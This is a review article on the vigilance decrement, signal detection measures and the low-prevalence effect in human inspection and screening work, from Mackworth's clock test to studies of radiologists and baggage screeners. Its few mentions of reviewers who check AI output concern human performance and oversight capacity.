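# Vigilance decrement and fatigue in long inspection and review work

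## How detection is measured and what can make it fall

Vigilance means staying alert, usually for something that rarely appears. Airport screeners depend on it, as do radiologists reading mammograms, inspectors looking for cracks in aircraft, proofreaders, and a growing number of people who check the output of AI systems. Norman Mackworth published the first major laboratory experiments on it in 1948. The typical failure, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement, is that people become less likely to detect occasional targets the longer they watch or inspect without a break.

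Employers and regulators need to know how long one person can keep finding errors. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output in high-stakes fields, states that the number of outputs needing review, multiplied by the reviewer time each one needs, must fit within the reviewer time available. For example, 400 outputs a day at three minutes each take 20 hours to review. Three people working seven hours each can cover that, but not if each can review well for only five hours. The paper notes that effective capacity may drop below the nominal figure under fatigue or overload. How far it drops, and after how long, must be measured, which is difficult because people miss targets for several reasons that tend to occur together.

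### Four reasons for missing a target

Time on task is how long a person has worked on the same task since the last break. It produces the vigilance decrement, and it is the only one of the four causes of falling detection that resets to zero at every break.

Prevalence is the share of inspected items that contain a target or error. When prevalence is low, people miss a larger share of targets, though how much larger depends on the task. Lapses of vigilance caused by boredom in a session with few targets can't fully explain this. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* describes experiments that mix a common and a rare type of target in the same session, so that the searcher is equally alert for both, and people generally still miss a larger share of the rare type. Low prevalence and lapses of vigilance do compound each other, because the penalty for rare targets grows with time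 on the task, according to *Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur*.

Fatigue is a looser term. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for air transport, defines it as a state of reduced mental or physical capability that results from sleep loss, long waking, the phase of the body clock or workload. *Fatigue in Aviation* distinguishes sleepiness, which comes mainly from lost sleep, time awake and a disrupted body clock, from mental fatigue, which comes mainly from time on task and cognitive workload. Because this usage makes time on task a cause of fatigue, it is one reason people confuse fatigue with the vigilance decrement. For inspection work it is more useful to separate them and to use "fatigue" only for reduced capacity or willingness to work after long effort, long waking or lost sleep. A screener who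 starts work at four in the morning after a sleepless night is fatigued from the first minute, while a well-rested one may show a vigilance decrement before the first break. *An Integrated Literature Review of Time-on-Task Effects*, which concerns doctors' meetings about cancer treatment, notes that a mentally demanding task need not be long to tire people.

Time pressure is a shortage of time per item, and it can affect someone who is rested and has only just started. *Flow-by-Flow* cites evidence from patent offices, where a promotion reduces the hours an examiner has for each application. After promotion, examiners searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less valid on average. Where a machine or a queue sets the pace, time pressure depends on the event rate, the number of items, both targets and non-targets, that a person must judge per minute. Event rate and prevalence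 together determine how often a target appears. At 30 items a minute and a prevalence of 1%, a target appears 18 times an hour on average.

A reviewer may be in the seventh hour of a night shift, 50 minutes after the last break, with one bad item in 500 and a backlog to clear. All four causes are then present, and an employer can't tell from a high miss rate alone which of them are responsible. To separate them, the employer would need records of the minutes since the last break, the hour of the shift and of the day, the share of bad items, and the seconds spent on each item. Comparing the first hour with the last can mislead, because if staff speed up towards the end of a shift to go home, some or all of the extra misses may come from haste.

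### Four outcomes and two quantities

Each judgement has four possible outcomes. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* (Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger, 2019) describes them for airport baggage screening.

| | The person reports a target | The person passes the item |
|---|---|---|
| The item contains a target | Hit | Miss |
| The item is sound | False alarm | Correct rejection |

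The hit rate is the share of real targets that the person reports, and the miss rate is the remainder. The false alarm rate is the share of sound items that the person wrongly reports. Industrial engineers often call a false alarm a type I error and a miss a type II error. If only a person's willingness to report changes, the hit rate and the false alarm rate rise or fall together. A screener who sent every bag for a hand search would have a hit rate and a false alarm rate of 100%.

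Signal detection theory is the standard way to separate willingness to report a target from ability to detect one. It assumes that looking at an item gives a person some amount of evidence that it contains a target. Targets produce more evidence on average, but the evidence is noisy. Some targets look harmless and some sound items look suspicious, so the bell curves of evidence for the two kinds of item overlap. The person reports a target whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold.

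Two numbers then describe performance. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the averages of the two curves in standard deviations. It measures how well the person can tell targets from non-targets, regardless of how readily they report targets. A d′ of zero means they can't tell them apart at all. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves. A positive c is called conservative because the person demands more evidence before reporting a target, which lowers both hits and false alarms. A negative c is called liberal and raises both.

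The formulas follow from placing zero at that midpoint. Sound items then average −d′/2 and targets average +d′/2, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the person reports everything above c:

hit rate = Φ(d′/2 − c)

false alarm rate = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, so that Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(1) is 84%.

### A worked example

An inspector with d′ = 2 and c = 0 has a hit rate of Φ(1), or 84%, and a false alarm rate of Φ(−1), or 16%. The hit rate can fall in two ways. If the inspector becomes stricter, so that c rises to 0.5 while d′ stays at 2, the hit rate falls to Φ(0.5), or 69%, and the false alarm rate falls to Φ(−1.5), or 7%. If the inspector loses sensitivity, so that d′ falls to 1.5 while c stays at 0, the hit rate falls to Φ(0.75), or 77%, but the false alarm rate rises to Φ(−0.75), or 23%. The last two columns apply these rates to 1,000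 items, of which 10 contain a target.

| Inspector | d′ | c | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Targets found, of 10 | Sound items flagged, of 990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2 | 0 | 84% | 16% | 8.4 | 157 |
| Stricter | 2 | 0.5 | 69% | 7% | 6.9 | 66 |
| Less sensitive | 1.5 | 0 | 77% | 23% | 7.7 | 224 |

False alarms fall when an inspector becomes stricter and rise when the inspector becomes less sensitive. A supervisor who sees only that hits have fallen from 84% to 69% cannot tell which has happened. The stricter inspector in the table has a hit rate of 69%, but so would an inspector with d′ = 1 and c = 0, whose false alarm rate would be 31%. Both d′ and c can be calculated from the hit and false alarm rates. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the equations, in which z converts a percentage to a position on the bell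 curve: d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate), and c is minus the average of the two z values.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. If the criterion has moved, the person can still tell good items from bad ones but needs a reason to report more of the doubtful ones, such as feedback on misses, a clear instruction, or a lower penalty for false alarms. Stanislaw and Todorov give the example of radiologists, who were found to disagree about the same X-rays partly because their criteria differed. Radiologists were then instructed to examine all images first with a liberal criterion and re-examine the positive ones with a conservative one.

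If sensitivity has fallen, asking the inspector to report more items is a poor remedy. To bring the less sensitive inspector back to 84% hits, c would have to drop to −0.25, and false alarms would climb to 31%, almost twice the original rate. This inspector needs something that makes targets easier to tell from non-targets, such as a clearer image, better training or more time per item. A rest break might restore either sensitivity or c, so an improvement in hits after a break does not show which one had changed.

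Stanislaw and Todorov attribute the falling hit rate of quality-control inspectors over a shift mostly to a change in criterion. They note that remedies based on this explanation would fail if the real cause were a loss of sensitivity. Vigilance researchers still disagree about which of the two changes.

### Where the two numbers mislead

*The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of the first 75 years of research, lists lapses of attention as a third cause of missed targets. The person dozes off, looks away or starts thinking about something else. Suppose the inspector with d′ = 2 and c = 0 is not attending at all for a fifth of the items. Hits fall to 67% and false alarms to 13%. The equations then give a d′ of about 1.6 and a c of about 0.35, which looks like lower sensitivity and a stricter criterion, even though both stayed the same while the inspector was attending.

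Very low false alarm rates, which are common in vigilance work, also make it hard to tell a loss of sensitivity from a change in criterion, however many hits a study records. For example, on an easy task with d′ = 4, raising the criterion from 0.5 to 1 lowers the hit rate from 93% to 84% and the false alarm rate from 0.6% to 0.1%. In a test with 100 sound items, there may well be no false alarms in either period. Because d′ can't be calculated from a rate of zero, researchers usually substitute half an error, which here gives a rate of 0.5%. The calculated d′ then drops from about 4.1 to 3.6, even though only the criterion has changed.

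The formulas also assume that the two bell curves are equally wide. Sterchi and colleagues reject this for baggage screening, where the curve for targets seems to be wider, possibly because some prohibited items are much harder to recognise than others. When that is so, the computed d′ goes up as a screener becomes stricter, without any gain in ability. They recommend reporting a second measure next to d′:

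d_a = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(hit rate) − s × z(false alarm rate)]

Here, s is the spread of the evidence for sound items divided by the spread for targets. A suggested value for X-ray images is 0.5. When s = 1, the measure reduces to d′.

### Counting misses in real work

In a laboratory, the experimenter knows where the targets are, but at work nobody does, so the records don't distinguish a missed crack from a correct rejection. Employers and researchers have two main ways to address this problem.

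A seeded error is a known error that someone plants in real work to test whether the reviewer catches it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes the same check for people who oversee AI agents (programs that carry out tasks largely on their own), with missed seeded errors as direct evidence of degraded judgement. Seeding raises the prevalence of errors, so it may change the behaviour it is meant to measure, and seeded errors may be easier or harder to spot than real ones. A precise measurement also requires many seeded errors. With 20 of them and a true hit rate of 84%, the standard error of the measured rate is about 8 percentage points, more than the whole drop from 84% to 77% in the example above.

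Double reading is the independent examination of the same item by two people. The second reader catches some of the first reader's misses, and disagreements between the two expose some of the misses. If two inspectors with d′ = 2 and c = 0 make unrelated errors, and a report from either one counts, they find 97% of targets with a false alarm rate of 29%. A single inspector who reported targets more readily, until false alarms reached 29%, would find 93%. Real pairs gain less than this, because a target that is hard for one reader tends to be hard for the other. When items are inspected in successive stages, detection also gets worse from one stage to the next, which *Pairing human and machine-vision in industrial inspection tasks* calls the fault rate effect. Each stage removes some of the faults, so faults are rarer in the next.

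Sometimes a machine checks the items first, and the human reviewer may then show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or its lack of a warning, in place of one's own check. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes reviewers who trust automated output too much, stop keeping up their own understanding of the task, and so fail to notice when the output is wrong. It lists decision fatigue separately, as a decline in scrutiny caused by repeated requests for approval. Shorter sessions might help with decision fatigue, but they would do little for a reviewer who already defers to the machine on the first item of the day and so no longer provides an independent check.

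## Mackworth's clock test and the dispute over what declines

During the Second World War, British aircrews flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay and watched radar screens for blips from German submarines. They were well trained and had good reason to try hard, yet they missed more blips as a watch went on, according to the chapter *Vigilance and Target Detection*. The Royal Air Force asked Norman Mackworth to investigate, and he set out to find the best length for a watch. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) dates the request to 1943 and describes how he examined the operators' working conditions before copying them in a laboratory.

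### The clock test

Mackworth's apparatus was a six-inch pointer that moved around a plain white surface like the hand of a clock, one step every second. Occasionally it made a double jump, moving twice the normal distance, which the watcher had to report. Arrabito, Abel and Lam (2007), in *Methods For Mitigating The Vigilance Decrement In An Auditory Sonar Monitoring Task*, give 12 double jumps in each half hour of a two-hour watch, 45 seconds to 10 minutes apart. Shalev (2022), in *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking*, gives 12 in 20 minutes. The two accounts would agree if each half hour included a ten-minute gap with no double jumps. A full watch would then have contained 48 double jumps in roughly 7,200 movements, or less than 0.7%.

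*Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that detection accuracy fell by about 10 percent after the first half hour and then more slowly for the rest of the two hours. Other laboratories found similar declines. *The vigilance decrement* reproduces curves from three of them, all with about 30 targets an hour. Detection fell from roughly 67% and 72% to a little above 50% in the first two, and from roughly 85% to about 75% in the third. Across many later experiments, detection stopped declining after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of the decline came in the first 15. These figures are group averages, and Hemmerich and colleagues point out that individuals rarely follow the smooth group curve, so it is a poor guide to when a particular person will start to miss targets.

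According to Shalev, Mackworth also tested what would restore performance. People who watched for half an hour and then rested for half an hour had recovered fully when they watched again. Others watched for two hours while waiting for instructions by telephone. Waiting made their detection worse overall, but it improved sharply when a single message came after an hour. Another group had a second display showing an aircraft that would supposedly enter a danger zone after an hour. Mackworth told them to be on high alert at that point and to expect more double jumps, but the warning had no effect. Telling people whether they had been right or wrong did help.

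The telephone message both interrupted people and encouraged them to try harder, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. This complicates the usual summary that interruptions work and urging does not. The failure of the danger-zone warning suggests that the interruption mattered more. So does a 1958 experiment by Jenkins, in which a 30-second break every five minutes greatly reduced the decline. Motivation probably still plays some part. Arrabito and colleagues cite a 1953 study in which people did better on a version of the clock test when the experimenter stayed in the room.

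### Criterion or sensitivity

The percentage of double jumps detected could fall because observers adopt a stricter criterion for reporting them or because they lose sensitivity. False alarms might have helped distinguish the two, but early researchers gave them little attention, treating them as guesses and correcting the hit rate for them. The Cambridge psychologist Donald Broadbent questioned this approach at a symposium in 1961. In several studies, false alarms had risen and fallen together with hits, as they would if people were changing how readily they reported a target. He suspected that such changes explained the whole decline.

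Broadbent and Margaret Gregory published their evidence in 1963. They analysed visual and auditory tasks with signal detection theory and concluded that people became stricter with time. *The vigilance decrement* points out that the hit rate did not fall in this experiment, so there was no decrement to explain. Their second study, in 1965, was better suited to the question. A light flashed every 3.5 seconds, with some flashes slightly brighter than the rest, and after every flash people said whether it was a target and whether they were sure. Again d′ showed no sign of falling.

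Jane Mackworth and Taylor reached the opposite conclusion, also in 1963. They used a clock whose hand moved smoothly, and the target was a brief pause. d′ fell as the session went on, even in a forced-choice version, where people must choose between alternatives and so cannot hold back a report.

Jane Mackworth's *Decision Interval and Signal Detectability in a Vigilance Task* (1965) reports results for each ten minutes on this continuous clock. One group watched for an hour, with 180 pauses of 0.17 seconds each, and could respond only once every five seconds. Their hit rate fell from 70% in the first ten minutes to 44% in the last, while their false alarm rate was 1.4% in both. A stricter criterion alone would have lowered the false alarm rate too, and d′ fell by 0.68. But 1.4% is little more than one false alarm per person in ten minutes, which is little data for calculating d′. The results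 from another group on the same task are more convincing, because their false alarm rate was around 4% throughout and d′ still fell by 0.46 in 40 minutes.

In a continuous task, nobody can count how often a watcher correctly reported nothing, so the false alarm rate depends on how long one assumes each decision takes. When she assumed a decision every 0.17 seconds instead of every five, the first group's loss of d′ changed from 0.68 to 0.59 and the other group's from 0.46 to 0.51, so the assumption can't explain the decline.

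Her further experiments suggested that both sides were right about their own tasks. With brighter flashes as targets, d′ fell when flashes came quickly and held steady when they came slowly. In 1968 she compared the smooth clock with Norman Mackworth's jumping one, and d′ fell only on the smooth clock. On that evidence, the jumping clock test, which founded the field, changes people's criterion but reduces their sensitivity little or not at all. Swets, one of the developers of signal detection theory, reviewed the existing studies in 1977. He found that people's criterion consistently became stricter, and that where d′ fell significantly, it fell by about 20%.

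### Which tasks reduce sensitivity

Parasuraman and Davies classified tasks as simultaneous or successive to try to predict when sensitivity would fall. In a simultaneous task, everything needed for the judgement is in front of the person, such as a pair of lines to compare for length. In a successive task, the person compares each item with a standard held in memory. Arrabito and colleagues class sonar monitoring as successive because the operator must remember what a submarine sounds like.

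In his 1979 review of earlier studies, Parasuraman found losses of sensitivity only where a successive task was combined with a high event rate, and not always then. Swets put the threshold for a high event rate at 24 items a minute, or one every 2.5 seconds. It made no difference whether people watched or listened, or how many sources they monitored.

Parasuraman then tested the idea with sounds, presented at 15 or 30 a minute over three 15-minute periods. In the simultaneous task, people heard bursts of noise and reported those that contained a tone. In the successive task, they heard tones and reported any that were slightly louder than usual. Hits and false alarms fell in all four combinations of task and rate, which suggests a stricter criterion throughout, but d′ fell only in the successive task at 30 a minute. In a second experiment, with lights, d′ again fell only in the successive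 task.

*The vigilance decrement* offers habituation as an alternative to the memory explanation. The nervous system responds less and less to a repeated stimulus, and a slightly louder tone is almost the same stimulus as the tones before it. A tone hidden in noise is quite different from noise alone, so the tone may remain as audible as before despite habituation to the noise. If memory is the problem, a reference example beside each item should help a reviewer, but it would do much less against habituation.

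See, Howe, Warm and Dember tested the taxonomy on a larger scale in 1995, combining 42 studies published between 1980 and 1992 with a total of 138 experimental conditions. For each condition, they divided the difference in sensitivity between the first and last periods of the watch by a measure of the random variation in the data. A positive number meant that sensitivity had fallen. The mean was 0.73 and the median 0.55. The mean is higher partly because of a few very large values, including one near 5, so the median better describes a typical condition. Both figures depend on how noisy the measurements were, so neither is a fall in d′ itself.

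The great majority of conditions showed some loss, which contradicted the view that only fast successive tasks reduce sensitivity. See and colleagues also found that the taxonomy needed another distinction, between sensory differences, such as brightness or loudness, and symbols such as letters and digits. The effect of a higher event rate depended on the combination:

| Comparison | Sensory difference | Letters, digits and other symbols |
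|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | Predicted loss shrinks modestly as items come faster | Predicted loss grows from near zero to about 0.5 |
| Successive | Predicted loss grows to about 1.0 | Predicted loss shrinks modestly as items come faster |

It is hard to see why speed should harm one combination and slightly help its neighbour. The table describes 138 particular conditions and may not predict the result for a new task.

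Targets in these experiments also appeared only briefly, unlike those in most inspection work. Speed, Silva and colleagues (2015) point out in *Determining the Optimal Time on X-ray Analysis for Transportation Security Officers* that the items were visible or audible for between 2 milliseconds and 1.5 seconds. A watcher who glances away for two seconds can miss such a target entirely, whereas a baggage screener can stop the belt and look again. Broadbent had already concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline when targets stay in view.

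### The problem of too few false alarms

Thomson, Besner and Smilek challenged the evidence for lost sensitivity in 2016. Many modern vigilance tasks are short and easy, so people make almost no false alarms from the start. A stricter criterion can then look like a loss of sensitivity because false alarms are already too rare to fall much further, as in the earlier example with d′ = 4.

Thomson and colleagues designed their experiment so that false alarms would be frequent enough to decline. People read a series of words and responded to any that named a four-legged creature. For one group, all the other words named everyday objects. For the second group, some of these were replaced with lures, the names of creatures without four legs, which were as common as the targets. Sensitivity calculated from all the responses fell in both groups. When the researchers compared responses to targets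 with responses to lures alone, sensitivity no longer fell, but the criterion still became stricter.

Suppose, for example, that targets produce on average 1.5 standard deviations more evidence than lures, and 4 standard deviations more than everyday objects. A person who reports 77% of targets then adopts a criterion that is stricter by half a standard deviation, and hits fall to 60%. False alarms to lures fall from 23% to 11%, which is easy to detect. False alarms to everyday objects fall from 0.06% to 0.01%, so a researcher who shows 500 of these objects in each period will probably record no false alarms in either and, without lures, would miss the change in criterion.

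Fraulini and colleagues replied in 2017 that the argument had theoretical, methodological and procedural faults. *The vigilance decrement* agrees with them on one point, that Thomson and colleagues had ignored large parts of the literature. This objection seems fair. Jane Mackworth and Taylor had recorded plenty of false alarms in most of their conditions, and Parasuraman had asked for confidence ratings, which give a sounder estimate of d′ than a few false alarms do. A floor on false alarms can't easily explain their results. It could explain many other results, but a single task using words can't show how many.

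Later work has supported part of the challenge. In a large study by Luna and colleagues (2021), people judged the direction of an arrow and had to notice when it was slightly out of line. Sensitivity appeared to fall, but only among participants whose false alarm rate was close to zero. In the same year, McCarley and colleagues used simulations to show that A′, a popular substitute for d′, drops whenever the criterion moves away from neutral, even if true sensitivity is constant. A measure that adds half a count to every tally of hits, misses and false alarms performed much better in those simulations, so low false alarm rates do not invalidate every analysis.

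McCarley and Yamani (2021) used a method that depends less on false alarms. They varied the strength of the signal and plotted how often people reported it at each strength, early and late in the watch. A stricter criterion moves this curve sideways, because people need a stronger signal before they respond. A loss of sensitivity makes the curve less steep. Lapses of attention lower its top, because an inattentive person will miss even the most obvious signal. McCarley and Yamani found all three changes.

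Román-Caballero and colleagues applied the method to Luna's data in 2022 and found that lapses better explained the apparent loss of sensitivity. Hemmerich and colleagues conclude that studies since McCarley and Yamani have confirmed only the stricter criterion and the lapses. Three of the four people who wrote that review had also collected Luna's data, so their view is not fully independent. *The vigilance decrement*, also from 2025, accepts that lapses and rare false alarms can both produce a false loss of sensitivity, but considers it unjustified to reject the loss in every kind of task. It recommends classifying the tasks again with methods that avoid these errors.

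The shift to a stricter criterion is therefore the best-supported part of the decrement, and there is now good evidence for lapses too. Sensitivity may well fall in fast tasks with faint, fleeting targets, but the figure of 0.73 probably overstates the drop. If most of the decline comes from the stricter criterion and lapses, breaks and feedback are more promising remedies than clearer images.

### Why detection declines

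In one family of the many explanations researchers have proposed, watching uses up a limited mental resource faster than the person can replace it. Consistent with this, decrements are often larger when the task is more demanding, and lack of sleep makes them worse. People also find vigilance tasks hard work. Arrabito and colleagues cite a 1996 study in which ratings of mental demand rose steadily through the watch. Practice seems to protect people, as a depletion theory would predict. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes an experiment by Fisk and Schneider in which several hundred training trials made detection almost effortless, and performance then stayed stable for the whole session.

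Yet more demand does not always produce a larger decline. Jerison asked people to monitor three displays at once and found that detection fell from the first target. Adams and colleagues gave people between 6 and 36 sources to monitor for several hours and found little or no decline, although people missed many targets throughout. Mackworth's telephone call is also hard to reconcile with depletion, since one short message would hardly restore a depleted resource. Few depletion theories specify what the resource is. Blood glucose is a candidate, but Hemmerich and colleagues cite reports that low blood glucose did not affect sustained attention. Defenders can answer that the brain draws on reserves of glycogen, a stored form of glucose, but nobody has shown that depleting these reserves causes the decline.

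Underload theories assume the opposite, that the work is too dull. Bored people begin to respond mechanically, or their thoughts drift. In some experiments people have done worse on an easy task than on two tasks at once. People also report more off-task thoughts as time goes on, and more varied or engaging tasks have improved performance. These findings fit well with the evidence for lapses, but boredom alone doesn't explain why harder tasks often produce larger decrements. Both extremes may be harmful. One study found a marked decline at low and high mental load and none at a middle level, though a later attempt did not replicate this.

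Thomson and colleagues proposed a compromise in 2015, called resource control. In their account, the amount of mental resource stays constant and the mind wanders by default. Keeping the mind on the task requires executive control, the ability to direct one's own thoughts toward a goal. This control weakens over time, so more of the resource goes to unrelated thoughts. The theory can explain why a person who is still capable of the work stops doing it well. Few studies have tested it directly. One found that people whose detection declined more also lost more executive control, but the correlation was small. Another found no decline in executive control. The theory also doesn't clearly explain why control would weaken while the amount of resource stays constant.

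Opportunity-cost models suggest that people weigh the benefit of continuing against the value of whatever else they could be doing, without necessarily being aware of it, and so gradually give less attention to a task that rarely rewards it. Rewards improve detection, but only briefly. Hancock gives motivation a larger role, arguing that the decrement is largely a product of experiments in which people are made to keep a pointless watch. Hemmerich and colleagues reply that detection also declines in realistic studies of automated driving and in surveillance work, where the task has an obvious purpose.

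Expectancy theories concern the criterion. Deese suggested in 1955 that people continually estimate from recent experience how often targets occur. A person who starts with too high an estimate reports too many targets at first, then learns that they are rare and becomes stricter. Craig developed this into probability matching, the idea that people adjust their criterion until they make about as many reports as there are targets. He reanalysed 30 published studies in 1978 and found that people usually began by reporting too often and moved towards one report per target. On this view, part of the decrement is a sensible correction, and a practice session with a realistic share of targets should reduce it.

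Matching reports to the number of targets can't fully explain the decline. Before one of Jane Mackworth's sessions, people practised with about three targets a minute, the same rate as in the session, so they had little reason to expect too many. For the group with an unmarked clock face, her figures work out to about 0.85 reports per target in the first ten minutes and 0.7 in the last ten. The group made too few reports at the start, and the shortfall grew.

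## Why rare targets are missed more often

Mackworth's double jumps were brief as well as rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, tested whether people also miss rare targets in pictures that stay in view until they answer. Untrained people looked at semi-transparent photographs of objects, overlapping on a noisy background much as in an X-ray of a packed bag, and said whether any of the objects was a tool. Tools appeared in 50%, 10% or 1% of the pictures. The miss rate rose as tools became rarer, from 7% at 50% prevalence to 30% at 1%. When tools were rare, people also made fewer false alarms and were much quicker to answer that there was no tool.

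The rise in misses when targets are rare is called the low-prevalence effect. Measuring it takes many images, because 2,000 images at 1% prevalence contain only 20 targets. Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, explains that his laboratory tested non-experts for this reason. A radiologist may read thousands of cases in a year, but won't read that many in an afternoon for an experiment.

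In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs examined still rarer targets, using millions of searches by people playing a game. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, 30 of the game's 78 illegal items each appeared less than 0.15% of the time, and players found them only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. The items also differed in appearance, which may account for some of the gap. The result still suggests that detection depends on how often each kind of target appears, as well as how often any target appears. For example, about 0.5% of mammograms show cancer, but fewer than 0.05% show an architectural distortion, which is one of its signs.

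### Two thresholds

Wolfe and Van Wert proposed the leading explanation in 2010. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, describe it as a two-stage model. The searcher selects one item in the image, gathers evidence about it, and reports a target if the evidence reaches an identification threshold. Otherwise, the searcher moves on to another item. A quitting threshold determines how long this continues before the searcher answers that there is no target.

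When targets become rare, the identification threshold rises and the quitting threshold falls. People therefore reject more of the doubtful items they look at and leave more items unexamined. Suppose at 50% prevalence a screener looks at 97% of the tools and recognises 96% of those, for a hit rate of 93%. At 1% prevalence, the screener looks at 85% and recognises 82% of those, so the hit rate falls to 70%. Of the 30 tools missed in every 100, the screener never looked at 15 and wrongly rejected the other 15. Persuading this screener to search every image completely would recover at most half of the misses.

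Eye tracking can distinguish these two kinds of miss. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (2019) reports that people look at fewer objects per image as targets become rarer. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* (2017) attributes most misses of rare targets to incomplete searches, and cites studies in which radiologists never looked near the cancer in more than a third of their misses.

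But early quitting can't be the only cause. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent, 2023) cites an experiment by Hout and colleagues in which people missed more of the rare targets even though they could not end the search early. Chen and Howe's own results only partly fit the model. In one of their two experiments, people took no longer to answer "absent" when targets were common, although a higher quitting threshold should have slowed them down.

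Most prevalence studies calculate d′ and c from the final answer to each image, which combines the effects of the two thresholds. An item nobody looks at can't produce a hit or a false alarm, so quitting a search early also makes a person appear stricter.

A stricter criterion is sensible if a miss and a false alarm are equally costly. With prevalence p, the criterion that minimises the total cost of errors is

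c = ln[((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)] / d′

where ln is the natural logarithm. For an inspector with d′ = 2, a prevalence of 1% and equal costs, this gives c = 2.3. In 1,000 items, the inspector would then find only one of the ten targets but would wrongly flag a sound item about once in every 2,000. That makes between nine and ten errors in all, compared with almost 160 at c = 0. For c = 0 to be the best choice, a miss must be 99 times as costly as a false alarm. In screening for cancer or bombs it may well be, but the searcher has to resist the pull of the odds to act on that.

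### The 2026 meta-analysis

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each covered the same kind of search at a low prevalence of 1% to 30%, mostly 2% to 5%, and at a medium prevalence of 40% to 60%. They expressed each change in the criterion, c, and in d′ as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. They subtracted the low-prevalence value from the medium one, so a negative g for c means that people were stricter when targets were rare.

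| | Average g | 95% confidence interval | Range expected in a new study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion | −1.80 | −2.14 to −1.46 | −3.50 to −0.10 |
| Sensitivity | 0.13 | −0.11 to 0.37 | −0.66 to 0.92 |

The criterion shift is very large. If the values of c follow bell curves of equal width, a g of −1.80 means that the average person at low prevalence is stricter than about 96% of people at medium prevalence. Sensitivity did not change reliably. The last column shows that sensitivity may still rise or fall considerably in a particular task, and that the criterion shift may almost vanish in some tasks.

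Caruso and colleagues then tested what affects the size of the shift. It grew by 0.054 for each percentage point of difference between the two prevalence levels, and it was larger by 0.97 in studies where people got feedback on their accuracy after every image. Feedback summaries after a block of images made no reliable difference, but all six estimates came from a single publication. Professionals shifted about as much as novices, and neither time limits nor the type of image had a reliable effect. Only two of the 24 tests were significant, and chance alone would produce about one. But Caruso and colleagues had predicted both results, which makes them more credible.

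Small studies tended to report larger shifts than big ones, which can happen when small studies with weak results go unpublished. Caruso and colleagues think real differences between the tasks are the likelier cause. They also had usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that met their criteria. People almost certainly become stricter about reporting targets when targets are rare, but the shift may be smaller than the average of −1.80 suggests. There is also little evidence for prevalences below 1%, where much real screening takes place.

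### What feedback does

When targets are rare and people get feedback after every image, the feedback mostly confirms that they were right to answer "absent". This may teach them how rare targets are and make them more reluctant to answer "present". Reviewers seldom get such feedback in real work. In a clinic or at an airport it is partial at best, according to Wolfe, and a patient whose cancer the radiologist missed may never return. Caruso and colleagues therefore warn that experiments with continuous feedback may overestimate how much rarity increases misses in many real settings.

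It is uncertain how much feedback adds to the shift. Several studies that directly compared performance with and without feedback found no reliable shift without it. Song and Wolfe (2024) reported this for road hazards, and Lyu and colleagues (2025) reported it for cancerous blood cells, with experts as well as novices. Subtracting the full 0.97 from the average shift of 1.80 would still leave about 0.8 for people without feedback, but the direct comparisons deserve more weight because studies with and without feedback may differ in many other ways.

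People who get no feedback may shift in the opposite direction, an effect that Levari and colleagues described in 2018 as prevalence-induced concept change. They asked people to sort items one at a time along a continuous scale. When one category became rarer, people widened it to include items they would previously have left out. Someone sorting dots from purple to blue, for instance, would start to call purplish dots blue once blue ones became scarce. One explanation is that a long run of "no" answers makes people doubt their idea of the target. When Lyu and colleagues added feedback to a similar task in 2021, people became stricter instead.

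Prevalence-induced concept change is less certain in visual search, where leaving out feedback has usually only removed the shift to a stricter criterion. Cox (2026), who also worked on the meta-analysis, reports an exception in a conference abstract, *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*. People searched for a letter T among Ls at prevalences of 80% and 20%. With feedback, 106 people missed more targets and gave up sooner at 20% than at 80%. Without feedback, another 98 people showed no reliable change in misses or search time but made more false alarms at 20%. Since 20% is far from rare, the result may not apply where one item in 500 is bad.

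Most of these experiments compared full feedback with none, but real feedback is often one-sided. A screener who flags a bag soon learns whether it held a threat, but usually hears nothing about the bags that passed. The screener therefore learns of every false alarm but almost no misses, which could raise the criterion even without feedback on every item.

### A test on working radiologists

In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested radiologists during their normal work at a large academic hospital. Over nine months, they added 100 mammograms, half of them with cancer, to the hospital's screening under fictitious names. Each case was read by one of 14 radiologists, who had agreed to take part but did not know which cases were planted. The added cases raised the prevalence of cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%. Nine months after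 that phase ended, six of the 14 read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session of about three hours, knowing that they were in a study.

The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory, where half the cases had cancer. All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one reader found each of the other eight, so all 15 were visible. The false alarm rate was lower in the clinic (20%, compared with 27% in the laboratory), but this difference was not statistically significant.

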